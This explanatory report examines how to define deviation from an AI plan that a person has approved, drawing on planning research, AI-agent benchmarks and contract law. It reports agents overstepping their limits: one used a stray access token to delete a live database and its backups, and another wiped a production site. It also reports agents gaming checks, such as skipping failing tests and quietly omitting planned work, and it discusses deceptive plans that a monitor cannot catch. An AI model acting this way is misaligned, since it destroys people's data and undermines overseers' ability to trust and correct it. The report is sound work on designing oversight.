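# Defining what counts as deviation from an approved AI plan

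## Approved plans and the gap between plan and execution

Plan approval is a way of supervising an AI system that works on someone's behalf. The system writes out what it intends to do, and a person or a second system accepts the plan, sends it back for revision or rejects it. The system starts work only after the plan is accepted. Some arrangements add a monitor, which compares the ongoing work with the plan and stops the system if it deviates.

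Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are coding agents, AI systems that read and edit code and run commands. Each offers a "plan mode" in which a developer reviews the proposed changes before the agent makes them. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about this practice and found that "an accepted plan does not bind its implementation." They then had agents carry out 32 plans that developers had accepted, and traced 51 commitments that had been included at the developers' request. The agents failed to keep nine of them. Some gap between plan and execution is unavoidable, because whoever carries out a plan has to supply the details it leaves open, so the hard part is deciding which differences matter.

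### The open agency model

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) proposed this division of labour as a general design for advanced AI. Drexler contrasted it with a "unitary agent", a single system that has its own goals, plans out of sight and acts on its plans. In an open agency, generative models produce several competing plans in response to a request, and independent critics compare the plans and help to select one. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in small increments, while monitors assess the results and guide changes to the plan. Each task is bounded, with a schedule and a budget, and the agents doing it are accountable to someone.

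Drexler's case for safety rests on these separations. A planning model that receives its goal as a prompt has no standing goal to defend against change. For one component to act on another's plan, the plan must exist outside the planner in a usable form, which people may also be able to read. A task with a deadline and a spending limit gives a system less reason to gather power than an open-ended goal does. In the later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler pointed out that human institutions already run large projects this way, such as spaceflight. The pattern also works on a small scale, as in Drexler's everyday example of travel planning, where the bounded task is making the reservations.

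The components are roles, and one powerful model could in principle fill several of them. Claude Code comes close to that. According to its documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude explores the code and writes a plan, and edits are normally blocked until the user approves the plan. The user can then approve it and start the work in "auto mode", in which a separate model reviews actions before they run and blocks any that go beyond the user's request or target unfamiliar infrastructure. In this mode, Claude is both planner and executor, the user is the approver, and the separate model is the monitor.

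*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a system for automated laboratories with limits closer to Drexler's budgets. Before running experiments, an AI agent must show the operator a card listing the sample wells it may touch, the objective, the number of injections it may use and the measurement method. The agent can't send anything to the instrument until the operator clicks "Approve". After that it runs without further sign-off, and software checks each submission against the approved terms.

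A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected that developers can also put time and budget limits on a unitary agent. That seems right, but it matters little here, because a limit gives a monitor something to check whatever the agent's architecture. The commenter's more serious objection was that a written plan may be deceptive, so approvers would need evidence from inside the model that it is not. A monitor that only compares execution with the plan cannot detect this deception. If the approved plan is harmful, an executor that follows it faithfully will do the harm and the monitor will find no deviation, so only a check at the approval stage can catch the problem.

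Drexler's essay also gives no test for when an executor has deviated from the plan, which is a more important gap for this report. Its monitors watch the work and prompt revisions, but anyone who wants them to stop the work has to supply that test.

### A worked example and its terms

Suppose a company wants to move the table that holds its customers' records from an old database server to a new one. An AI system proposes six steps, and an engineer approves them:

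1. Back up the customer table.
2. Create the new table on the new server.
3. Copy the rows.
4. Check that the row counts match.
5. Switch the application over to the new table.
6. Delete the old table.

The purpose is to run the application from the new server with every record intact, and to let the company recover the records if a step goes wrong or a disk fails along the way.

The *approved plan* is this description of the work as the engineer accepted it. The *executor* is the system that carries it out, and the *monitor* is the person or system that compares execution with the plan and can halt the executor. The *trace* is the ordered record of the actions the executor took, here a list of database commands and file writes. The *end state* is the condition of the world when execution stops, here which tables exist, what they contain and which of them the application reads.

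A *departure* is any difference between execution and the plan's wording, harmless or not. A *deviation* is a departure that the rule in force counts as non-conforming, so some departures are not deviations. An act that follows the plan word for word can also be a deviation if it defeats the plan's purpose and the rule counts it as non-conforming. A *halt* stops the executor before its next action but undoes nothing, so a halt halfway through step five could leave part of the application reading the old table and part reading the new one.

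Other writers use "deviation" more loosely. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and extracted 6,623 reports of agents handling delegated work in ways their users did not expect. They labelled 11.5% of these reports "execution deviation", meaning the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. That category depends on what the user expected, whereas a monitor needs a rule it can apply to a trace.

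### Wording and purpose

Two questions sort any execution of the six steps: did the executor keep to the wording, and did it serve the purpose?

| | Purpose served | Purpose defeated |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording kept** | The executor follows the six steps in order and sends the backup to a separate machine. | The executor writes the backup to the disk that holds the old table. |
| **Wording broken** | The executor creates the new table before it makes the backup. | The executor skips the backup and deletes the old table before checking the counts. |

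Full compliance and plain failure are easy to judge. The other two cases cause the trouble.

Step one, "back up the customer table," names no location, so a copy on the same disk satisfies it. That copy would help if a bad command scrambled the table but left the disk alone, which is perhaps why an executor might settle for it. But anything that destroys the disk destroys both the original and the copy. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) advises water utilities to keep three copies of their data on two kinds of media, with one copy offsite, and to store backups apart from the systems they protect. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a database guide from the hosting company Railway, similarly warns that wiping a volume (a virtual disk) deletes all of that volume's backups, and that only copies exported elsewhere survive.

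PocketOS, a Railway customer that makes software for car rental firms, met this problem in April 2026. A coding agent was working in a test environment for the company when it hit a credential error. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a Railway volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The backups were on the same volume, according to the founder's account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, so one command deleted both. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs slightly. It says that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway, which also keeps offsite copies for disasters, had since recovered the data.

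A careful plan does not necessarily prevent damage during execution. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* recounts first-hand the move of a website to Amazon's cloud under a migration strategy that its author still considers reasonable. The coding agent accidentally wiped the live infrastructure of a different site, a course platform that held two and a half years of submissions, and its automatic snapshots. Recovery took about 24 hours and needed help from Amazon's support staff.

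By contrast, creating the new table before the backup doesn't change the result, because an empty table on the new server doesn't affect the old one. The plan puts the backup first only because steps in a list have to be in some order. A strict reader of the trace would still record a departure at the executor's first action. A partial-order plan, which fixes the order of two steps only where it matters, would leave these two unordered.

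The same mismatches occur in real projects. One developer in the study by Felder and colleagues wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one, so the accepted plan introduced a shared module for the program's data access. The agent created the module but routed only one call through it, then edited the other places individually across 34 files. It had arguably completed the step as written, but without achieving the step's purpose. In a blunter example from the Reddit reports that Mittal and colleagues gathered, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped.

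Sorting a real execution into one of the four cases can be difficult. In another of Felder's runs, the plan ruled out a particular way of setting a list's sort order, but the agent used it anyway. The software passed all 13 tests for the task, but the tests did not cover the rendered interface, where any harm would have appeared, so the departure's effect on the plan's purpose is unknown. Passing tests was also a poor guide for another implementation in the study, which passed every test for its task even though the agent had stopped after the server-side work and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

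### Why a halt needs a definition

Suppose the engineer tells the monitor only to halt the executor "if it deviates". If the monitor treats any difference from the plan's wording as deviation, it will stop the migration when the new table appears before the backup, but it will allow the same-disk backup because nothing in the trace contradicts step one. If it instead treats any threat to the plan's purpose as deviation, it will allow the early table and stop the same-disk backup, provided someone has told it what the backup is for. The monitor is working correctly in both cases. Until the engineer chooses between these readings, approving the plan gives the company no particular protection.

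The choice must also be made in advance. Courts interpret a contract after the parties have disagreed over it, but a halt has to come between one action and the next. In the migration, the sixth step destroys the old table, so the monitor needs a definition of "back up" before the executor reaches that step. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds by the founder's count. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions made through its programming interface, as its dashboard already did. The delay gives a person time to object but doesn't settle which deletions they should object to.

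People who approve plans also do not reliably notice problems without help. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents about 23 kinds of failure. The kinds that users rated more serious tended to be those they expected to be harder to notice.

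A planner can write a plan in three basic ways, and what a monitor can check depends on which one the planner uses. The plan can fix the steps by listing the actions the executor is to take, so that the monitor can match each entry in the trace against the list. It can fix the outcome by describing the end state and leaving the method to the executor. Or it can fix an envelope, a set of declared limits on effects, resources and conditions within which the executor may choose its own actions. The laboratory's approval card sets this kind of envelope for wells and injections.

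Whichever form the plan takes, the monitor can make two kinds of mistake. A nuisance halt is one triggered by a harmless departure from the plan or by no departure at all, such as stopping the migration because the new table came first. A missed deviation is one that the monitor lets pass, such as the same-disk backup under a rule that requires a recoverable copy. Users already complain that AI agents make both kinds of mistake when deciding for themselves whether to stop and ask. Mittal and colleagues counted 276 reports of agents that took consequential actions without asking and 81 of agents that asked when they should have carried on. Those figures come from people who chose to post about a bad experience, so they do not measure how often either mistake happens. Needless questions are also easy to notice, while a failure to ask may go unnoticed until somebody needs the backup.

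## Fixing the steps and leaving their order open

A plan that lists steps allows a set of traces, and an execution deviates from the plan if its trace is not in that set. A monitor has to apply this test before the work is finished, so it checks whether the actions so far begin at least one allowed trace. It halts the executor if adding the next action would make this false.

Suppose the engineer in the migration example meant the six steps as a strict sequence. The set then contains a single trace: back up, create, copy, check, switch, delete, each once. Creating the new table before the backup is a deviation. So is running the backup a second time because the connection dropped during the first attempt. The monitor also stops the executor from restoring the backup to a spare machine to see whether it works, even though this is more care than the plan required.

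To avoid these nuisance halts, the engineer has to approve more traces, too many to list for a long plan. Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes courses of action from a formal description of a problem, has a compact way to describe many orders at once.

### Partial-order plans

In automated planning, an action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it can run, and *effects*, the conditions it makes true or false. Given a starting state, a goal and the available actions, a planner looks for a way to reach the goal. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) observes that people think of plans as sequences because they usually carry them out one step at a time, but that a plan need not be a sequence. Recording only some of the orderings avoids "premature commitments to a particular order". Sacerdoti's NOAH programs, described in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*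 (1975), used this representation both to make plans and to monitor their execution. Such a planner adds an ordering only when it has a reason to, a policy researchers came to call *least commitment*.

A partial-order plan is a set of steps plus ordering constraints. Each constraint requires one step to come before another, but other steps may come between them. In *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, Minton, Bresina and Drummond call any full sequence that respects all the constraints a *linearization*. The linearizations are the completions the plan allows, so a monitor should accept them as traces. A fully ordered plan has only one linearization, while a plan with six steps and no constraints has 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720.

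Researchers originally left the order of steps open to make planning faster. Minton and colleagues thought flexible execution was a weak argument for partial-order planners, because a program can take a finished sequence from any planner and remove the unnecessary ordering constraints with little computation. This is convenient for plan approval, because the system proposing the migration can write an ordinary numbered list and a second program can relax its order before the engineer sees it, provided someone has stated each step's preconditions and effects.

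Bäckström (1998), in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans*, distinguished two ways to loosen a plan. *Deordering* only removes ordering constraints, while *reordering* may also reverse them. Bäckström's example is a car-assembly plan that takes 29 time units if the actions run one after another. Even with actions running in parallel, deordering can't bring it below 25, but reordering can. Deordering is the better choice for an approved plan because it always still allows the original sequence. After a reordering, that sequence might count as a deviation.

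### Causal links

A program that removes unnecessary orderings needs a way to identify the necessary ones. The planner NONLIN, which Tate (1977) described in *Generating Project Networks*, used *causal links* to keep track of them. A causal link records that one step, the producer, makes true a condition that a later step, the consumer, needs. Another step *threatens* the link if it would make the condition false and the ordering constraints allow it to run between the producer and the consumer. The planner removes the threat by constraining that step to run before the producer or after the consumer.

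Once every precondition has a link and no link is under threat, every order the plan allows will work. This avoids having to test each order, and twenty unordered steps can be arranged in more than two quintillion ways. In *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (1991), McAllester and Rosenblatt turned a version of Tate's procedure into a simple algorithm that returns only valid plans, finds one whenever one exists and never examines the same partial plan twice.

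The links for the migration might look like this:

| Condition | Producer | Consumers | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old table exists | True at the start | Back up, copy, check | Delete |
| The new table exists | Create | Copy | None |
| The rows are on the new server | Copy | Check | None |
| The row counts match | Check | Switch | None |
| The application reads the new table | Switch | Delete | None |
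| A backup exists | Back up | Delete | None |

*Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (Islam, Noor and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible reasons for putting one step before another. The earlier step may produce a condition that the later step needs, rely on a condition that the later step destroys, or destroy a condition that the later step then restores for some further step. A planner can drop any ordering that none of these reasons supports.

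The migration's create, copy, check, switch and delete steps form a chain, because each produces something the next one needs. The backup has to come before the deletion because the deletion requires a backup to exist and destroys the data that the backup reads. Nothing in the table connects the backup to the other four steps.

### Five permitted orders or two

With these links, the backup can come before the creation or directly after the creation, the copying, the check or the switch, so 5 of the 720 possible orders conform.

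All five finish with the application running from the new server and the old table gone. But in three of them, copying starts before there is a backup, so the company loses its records if the old disk fails partway through. Leaving the backup until just before the deletion is also a problem because customers' changes are going to the new table by then, and the old one is out of date.

The algorithm worked correctly, but the table of links doesn't record that the engineer wanted a recoverable copy to exist during the risky work. Once the engineer lists copying as a consumer of the backup, the backup must come before the copying, and two orders remain. The executor can make the backup first, or create the empty new table and then make the backup. The monitor now accepts this harmless swap and stops an executor that begins copying without a backup.

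Islam and colleagues measure a plan's flexibility as the share of all pairs of steps that remain unordered. Six steps make 15 pairs. The version with five possible orders leaves four pairs unordered, for a score of 0.27, and the version with two leaves one, for a score of 0.07. Across 3,345 benchmark plans from 46 planning domains, basic deordering gave a mean score of 0.247. Also grouping steps into blocks, which can swap places as long as their steps don't interleave, raised the mean to 0.339. A strict sequence therefore imposes many needless orderings on a typical benchmark plan. But the score also rises when someone forgets a link, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the plan is good.

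A missing link can even lead to the backup being deleted. Two of the methods in the same comparison delete redundant steps as they loosen a plan, and they would treat the backup as redundant if neither a later step nor the goal needs it.

A strict sequence has the underrated advantage of preserving orderings whose reasons nobody wrote down. If an engineer puts the backup first out of habit, it stays first even though the engineer never explained why. A program that loosens the plan will keep only the orderings that have written reasons.

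Partial ordering also doesn't allow retries or added checks, since every linearization contains each step exactly once. The engineer has to permit these separately, for instance by letting the executor run read-only commands at any point or repeat a failed backup. Permitting all retries would be risky, because if the copying stops halfway and the executor restarts it, some rows may be copied twice. Leaving two steps unordered also doesn't mean that the executor may run them simultaneously, since, as Islam and colleagues note, they may need the same resource. Process-mining software can score how far a trace is from the nearest allowed one, but someone still has to decide which extra actions to allow.

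### The level of description

So far the monitor has matched trace entries to plan steps as if both had the same level of detail. A real trace consists of individual commands, and a step such as "back up the customer table" may take a dozen of them. Hierarchical planning was developed for plans with several levels of detail.

Georgievski and Aiello (2014) describe the usual scheme in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*. An executor can carry out a *primitive task* directly, but a planner has to break a *compound task* down. A *method* pairs a compound task with a network of subtasks and the constraints on them, and the planner applies methods until only primitive tasks are left. In Tate's 1977 paper, for example, a task called "decorate" expands into six lower-level actions in a partial order. A compound task can have several methods, so a plan can fix the task and leave the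 method open.

A task that one person treats as primitive may be one that another has to break into smaller steps. *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) describes the port of Bremen, which handles six million cars a year. Its top-level plan has six actions, which are to unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat and deliver. That plan is easy to write by hand. It is harder to turn an action such as "store" into procedures for registering and moving a particular car, when the car may be damaged or the storage area unavailable. Someone who approved the six actions would have approved very little of what happens to any given car.

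The migration has the same structure. Suppose the method for the backup is to export the table to a file, send the file to a separate machine and confirm that the two copies are identical. An executor that leaves the file on the old disk follows the six steps but not the method. The same is true of an executor that copies the whole disk to another machine instead of exporting one table, though this departure is harmless. Whether either executor has deviated depends on whether the engineer's approval covers only the six steps or also the method.

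Adding detail can also change the order of the steps above it. Tate (1976) describes how NOAH helped guide an apprentice mechanic through jobs such as assembling an air compressor. If the apprentice couldn't perform a task as described, the system broke it down further, which could mean reordering part of the plan.

The same could happen in the migration if the separate machine that receives the backup is the new server, and "create the new table" begins by formatting that server's disk. Formatting the disk after the backup is made would destroy the backup, so of the two permitted orders, only the one that creates the table first is safe. The engineer's original list puts the backup first, so a monitor enforcing that list literally would allow the destructive order and halt the safe one.

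An engineer could approve a library of methods along with the plan, so that the allowed traces are all those the methods can generate. The engineer would then be approving the quality of the library too. Georgievski and Aiello recount that the International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, a hierarchical planner, in 2000 because its badly written domain knowledge led it to produce plans that did not solve the problems.

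### Arguments for and against fixing the steps

The main argument for fixing the steps is that a monitor can compare each action with the plan before the action runs. It can then block the deletion while any earlier step is unfinished, and it can block any action that belongs to no step. For example, a list of steps for the PocketOS agent's task is unlikely to have included deleting a storage volume.

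A trace shows which commands ran but not whether they worked. For example, a backup command can finish normally and leave an empty file. Causal links help because they identify the condition each step relies on. Before the deletion, the monitor can test whether a usable backup exists instead of looking for the backup command in the trace. This check is more reliable, but it requires access to the systems involved as well as the trace.

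Fixed steps also fail easily when circumstances change. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of a traveller going from Trento in Italy to Canberra. The traveller leaves many details open at the start, skips a planned lunch at Milan airport for lack of time, and has to revise the plan when a delay in Hong Kong means missing the last connection. The researchers argue that an actor should keep refining and repairing its plan as it goes, and should carry out a ready-made plan unchanged only in exceptional cases.

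*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) draws a related distinction between plans as programs to execute and plans as communication, like instructions in ordinary language. An AI agent given six English sentences is closer to the second case, and it has to interpret them before it can act.

An engineer can make a plan less brittle by leaving the order of some steps open, including alternative methods and permitting retries, all of which prevent needless halts. Some surprises will still fall outside the plan, and because the engineer did not consider them when approving it, there is a good case for stopping to ask. The delay is worth accepting before an irreversible deletion, but not when little is at stake. A planner can reduce these halts by working backwards from the goal to check whether the remaining steps would still succeed.

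The other common complaint is that a list of steps doesn't cover how the executor performs each one, as with the backup on the same disk. The engineer can describe the step in more detail, but the description will still leave things out. "A separate machine" could share a power supply with the old server, or the only key to an encrypted backup could be on the disk that fails.

Ghallab and colleagues suggest that a plan can stay partial as long as the likely mistakes are too minor to justify the modelling and planning needed to prevent them. By that standard, the plan should describe the backup and the deletion carefully but need not do the same for the creation of an empty table. Even for the backup, it may be easier to state what the company must be able to recover than to list every command for making the copy.

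## Fixing the outcome

An approved plan can instead describe the end state and leave the method to the executor. In automated planning, a goal is a formula that the final state must satisfy. An outcome rule works the same way: a trace conforms if the goal conditions hold when execution stops, whatever actions it contains. For the migration, the engineer might approve four conditions:

1. The new table holds every customer record, unaltered.
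2. The application reads the new table.
3. The old table no longer exists.
4. A usable backup exists on a separate machine.

The monitor now inspects the systems instead of matching commands against a list. The fourth condition rules out the same-disk backup that satisfied the wording of step one. The executor can repeat a failed backup, test a restore on a spare machine or copy the rows by a method the engineer doesn't know, without causing a halt.

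### Where the two rules disagree

Suppose two executions finish in the same state. In one, the executor follows the six steps. In the other, it skips the row count, and the copy happens to be complete. Under a rule that fixes the steps, only the second execution counts as a deviation. Under a rule that fixes the outcome, neither does, even though the second succeeded by luck.

Suppose two executions produce the same trace, with all six steps in order. In one, the copy is perfect. In the other, the copying tool turns the accented letters in customers' names into question marks, which leaves the row counts unchanged. The step rule accepts both executions, but the outcome rule rejects the second.

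So neither rule is simply stricter than the other, and an experiment on detecting harm by AI agents found a similar pattern. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared two AI judges that used the same model and the same list of harms. The trace judge read the trace of each run, while the state judge had read-only access to the systems the agent had worked on. Of 127 real harms on which both gave a verdict, both caught 66, only the state judge caught 33, only the trace judge caught 10, and both missed 18. In one case that only the state judge caught, an agent had replaced a user's saved payment card with a decoy, which appeared in the trace as an ordinary write. The state judge also raised more false alarms, 14 on 86 harmless runs compared with the trace judge's 6. The judges were looking for harm and had no approved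 plan to compare with, so these figures don't measure how often the two definitions of deviation disagree, but they do suggest that a monitor should look at both kinds of evidence.

### What has to stay the same

The four goal conditions don't cover the rest of the old server. An executor could delete the company's invoices to free up disk space and still meet all four. Program specifications deal with this by separating the *postcondition*, which requires the requested change, from the *frame condition*, which restricts all other changes.

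Checking that an agent made the requested changes is much easier than checking that it changed nothing else. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct runs from two benchmarks for AI agents and edited them to add unrequested changes or leave out work. One task in AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, is to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three. When Abrich sent the last request twice, the run still passed, because the tests matched each new request to an expected payment by its recipient but didn't count the requests. In WorkArena, which uses business forms, the checker passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra field when it ran once after submission. None of the omissions or wrong values that Abrich planted produced a confirmed false pass. However, Abrich designed the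 edits after reading the checkers' code, so the contrast partly reflects where Abrich looked for loopholes.

A test requiring the right number of payment requests fixed the first fault. A similar test for a music task rejected duplicate songs, but it still accepted an earlier run in which the agent had also started playing music. Each added test checks one more thing that should have stayed the same, but other such things always remain unchecked.

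This is a form of the *frame problem*, which Abrich traces to work by McCarthy and Hayes in 1969. A full description of an action must specify what it leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, and almost everything is unchanged. Planning languages avoid the problem by assuming that an action alters only the facts listed among its effects, but real commands can have effects that nobody listed. Under an outcome rule, even a listed effect is acceptable if the goal conditions don't cover it.

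Adding "nothing else may change" would be too strict, because log files grow during the migration, customers place orders, and the backup itself takes up space. Abrich's comparison had to ignore record numbers and timestamps. A more practical frame condition lists the changes the executor may make and counts any other change it makes as a deviation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this approach to measure collateral damage, which it defines as writes outside an explicit authorization set. The engineer then has a finite list to write, but the monitor has to distinguish the executor's changes from customers' changes.

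### Harms missing from the end state

Even a complete frame condition does not cover changes that the executor makes and then reverses. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that detects harm by testing the final state, gives the example of a permission that an agent widens and later restores. In the migration, the executor might upload the customer records to an outside service to compare them, then delete the upload. The final state would be the same as if the records had never left the company.

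Reading and sending information can also do harm without changing any database. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs by three AI models on a customer-service benchmark that scores agents mainly by results. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved a breach of procedure, such as breaking the company's rules or misstating them to the customer. GPT-5, one of the three models tested, also judged the breaches, so the exact shares depend on its judgement. But even 27% is large for runs the benchmark had counted as correct.

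An outcome rule can also catch a deviation too late. If the monitor waits until execution stops before checking the customers' names, it will find the question marks after the executor has deleted the old table. There would be nothing left to halt, and the company would have to rely on the backup. Some effects appear even later. In one test by Setia and colleagues, involving software that records keystrokes, the harm had not yet appeared when the state judge inspected the system. A faulty backup may also seem usable until someone tries to restore it.

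### Conditions on the whole run

Planning researchers have a way to express requirements about what happens before the end. PDDL is the standard language for describing planning problems, and its earlier versions tested a goal only in the final state. Gerevini and Long, in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended it so that a goal can apply to the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, define the main conditions as follows, where φ and ψ are statements about a state:

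- **always φ**: φ is true in every state.
- **sometime φ**: φ is true in at least one state.
- **at-most-once φ**: φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch of states.
- **sometime-before φ ψ**: if φ is true in a state, ψ was true in an earlier one.
- **sometime-after φ ψ**: if φ is true in a state, ψ is true in that state or a later one.

The engineer could add three of these to the migration's goal conditions:

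| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can never read the customer records | `(always (not (public customer-records)))` |
| A backup exists before copying starts | `(sometime-before (copying-started) (backup-exists))` |
| The application goes offline no more than once | `(at-most-once (application-offline))` |

The first condition prevents the executor from widening a permission, even if it later restores it. The second, whose formula lists the later event first, prevents the executor from leaving the backup until the end. The third allows only one interruption during the switch. It doesn't limit how long the interruption lasts, but PDDL3 has separate deadline operators for that.

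These conditions are easy to get slightly wrong. The second would let the executor make a backup, delete it and then start copying, because a backup existed in an earlier state. The engineer probably meant `(always (or (not (copying-started)) (backup-exists)))`, which requires the backup to remain in place from the moment copying begins.

A condition can support a halt only if a breach can become certain before the run ends. Bonassi and colleagues put "always", "at-most-once" and "sometime-before" in one class because a breach shows up partway through and later actions can't repair it. A run can still satisfy "sometime" or "sometime-after" until its last state, so a monitor can't fault it earlier. Suppose the engineer wants the executor to test the backup by restoring it. A "sometime" condition would let the executor delete the old table first and promise to run the test later. The condition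 `(sometime-before (old-table-deleted) (restore-tested))` requires the test to come first, which gives the monitor grounds to block the deletion until the test is done.

Bonassi and colleagues also show how to block an action before it causes a breach. Their method uses an action's listed effects to work out when the action would break a condition, then adds a precondition that rules those cases out. For a "sometime-before" condition, it keeps a marker that records whether the earlier requirement has ever been met. The deletion is then unavailable until the marker for the restore test is set. They designed this for planners, but a monitor could use the same check if the listed effects match what the commands do.

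PDDL3 describes states, not actions. Gerevini and Long chose this restriction, though they acknowledged that conditions on actions would be useful. To forbid the executor from sending records elsewhere, the engineer must therefore define a fact such as "records sent", which becomes true at the first transfer and stays true. The monitor again needs the trace, because something has to detect the transfer and set that fact.

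Researchers now apply this kind of check to AI agents. *MANTRA* (2026) generates tests over an agent's whole trace because the final state can't show whether the agent followed the correct procedure. In one scenario, a requested computer screen is already in stock, so a trace fails if the agent orders another. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks recorded runs against multi-step safety policies, since an agent can do harm through a series of individually ordinary actions. It treats reliable records of where data came from as necessary for enforcing such policies.

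### Two measures of following a plan

A plan can also fix the intermediate states it should pass through, which is stricter than fixing the final state but still leaves the choice of actions open. It then needs a rule for what to do when something knocks execution off course. Montesino Valle and Cashmore, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Plan Execution*, a 2022 workshop paper, trained agents by trial and error to follow plans of this kind and proposed two measures of success. If P is the set of planned states and E the set of states the agent actually visits, the measures are:

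- planned states visited = |P ∩ E| / |P|, where higher is better
- time off the plan = |E \ P| / |E|, where lower is better.

The measures agree when nothing goes wrong, but they can rank agents differently after a disturbance. An agent can then go back for the states it missed or rejoin the plan further on. In the paper's illustration, the agent that goes back visits all the planned states, but 50% of the states it visits are off the plan. The agent that rejoins further on visits only 60% of the planned states, but only 40% of the states it visits are off the plan.

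The migration could present the same choice. Suppose a fault switches the application to the new table before the executor has checked the row counts. The executor could switch back, check the counts and switch again, a detour that takes it through every planned state. Or it could continue from its current state and delete the old table without a check. The detour is clearly better here. Montesino Valle and Cashmore suggest that visiting every state suits work such as fire surveillance, where each planned observation matters, while staying close to the plan suits several robots sharing a space, where an unexpected detour could get in another robot's way.

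The conflict was less visible in their experiments, which used an 8 × 8 grid with random moves, unexpected obstacles or missing plan steps. An agent rewarded for visiting planned states did best on both measures with random moves and with obstacles, while agents rewarded for staying close to the plan did best with missing steps. The researchers suggest that the random-move result may be due to the grid, where an agent can undo any move, so returning to the plan is the quickest way to visit every planned state. A database deletion can't be undone this way. The researchers conclude that the right measure depends on the domain, which leaves the choice to whoever approves the plan.

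### Design and performance specifications

US procurement law has long distinguished between a *design specification*, which tells the contractor how to do the work, and a *performance specification*, which states the required result and leaves the method to the contractor. It does so because the distinction affects who pays when a project goes wrong.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. The government's plans required him to move a sewer that crossed the site and specified the new section's dimensions, material and location. Spearin followed them, and the government accepted the work. About a year later, heavy rain and a high tide burst the sewer and flooded the excavation. A dam in a connecting sewer had diverted water into it, and none of the plans showed the dam. Spearin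 refused to continue unless the government took responsibility for the sewers, and the government cancelled the contract.

The Court ruled for Spearin and upheld a judgment of $141,180.86. The government had implicitly guaranteed that the sewer would be adequate if built to the design it prescribed. The contract required Spearin to inspect the site and check the plans, but not to judge whether the design would achieve its purpose. The Court contrasted this case with an ordinary fixed-price promise to produce something, where the contractor bears the cost of unforeseen difficulties.

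Courts distinguish design specifications from performance specifications largely by how much discretion the contractor had. In the Federal Circuit's *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025), a builder sought $1.8 million because Maryland's rules required a different stormwater system from the one it had inferred from the Army's drawings. The drawings were approximate and the contract left the design to the builder, so the court found a performance specification and the builder bore the cost. A single contract can contain both kinds. In the Federal Circuit's *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA* (2025), an instruction to "match existing building foundations", which were 18 inches thick, was a design specification. The government had therefore implicitly guaranteed the foundation's design, but the foundation needed to be at least 43 inches thick. The same contract's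 ventilation requirements were a performance specification and carried no such guarantee.

Each instruction in an approved AI plan can be sorted in the same way. If the engineer says to put the backup on the old disk and the disk fails, the executor has not deviated and the plan needs correcting. If the engineer asks for a copy that would survive the loss of that disk, the executor is responsible for choosing a suitable place. "Back up the customer table" lets the executor choose the location but doesn't state what the backup must survive, so there is no standard for judging the result. The analogy helps to separate a faulty plan from faulty execution, but it doesn't extend to compensation, since an AI system can't pay for the damage.

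Contract law suggests that the engineer should be careful about fixing both the steps and the outcome. A legal digest on performance specifications from the National Academies Press warns that when a contract's prescribed methods conflict with its required results, the public agency that wrote the contract is liable under *Spearin*. If an AI plan contains the same conflict, anything the executor does will deviate from it, so the plan should specify which requirement takes priority or tell the executor to stop and ask.

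### Freedom of method and the means it permits

The case for an outcome rule is that the executor often knows more about the method than the person approving the plan, especially once work has begun. The revised federal purchasing rules in *FAR Overhaul* reflect a similar view. They direct agencies, as far as practicable, to describe the functions, performance or essential physical characteristics they need, and not to "dictate detailed design solutions prematurely". An executor who is free to choose the method can work around a broken tool or an unavailable server without halting unnecessarily.

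However, the engineer has to be able to measure the result. The National Academies Press digest gives the example of specifying a light fixture by its brightness instead of its make and model, but reports that performance specifications are often ambiguous and lack measurable standards. "Every record unaltered" is measurable if the monitor can compare the two tables before the old one disappears, but "the application works properly" can't be measured until someone decides what to test.

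The more serious objection is that an outcome rule permits any means the engineer did not think to exclude. If the volume the PocketOS agent deleted had held only test data, a rule about the end state might well have allowed the whole episode, including the agent's use of an access token from an unrelated file. An executor could also finish the migration by switching off security checks or, if there is no spending limit, by renting far more computing power than the job needs.

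Conditions on the whole run can rule out particular methods, but only those somebody anticipated. For an irreversible step such as the deletion, it makes sense for the plan to state what must be true beforehand and name the exact table the executor may delete, even if it leaves the method open for other steps.

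## Fixing limits on effects and resources

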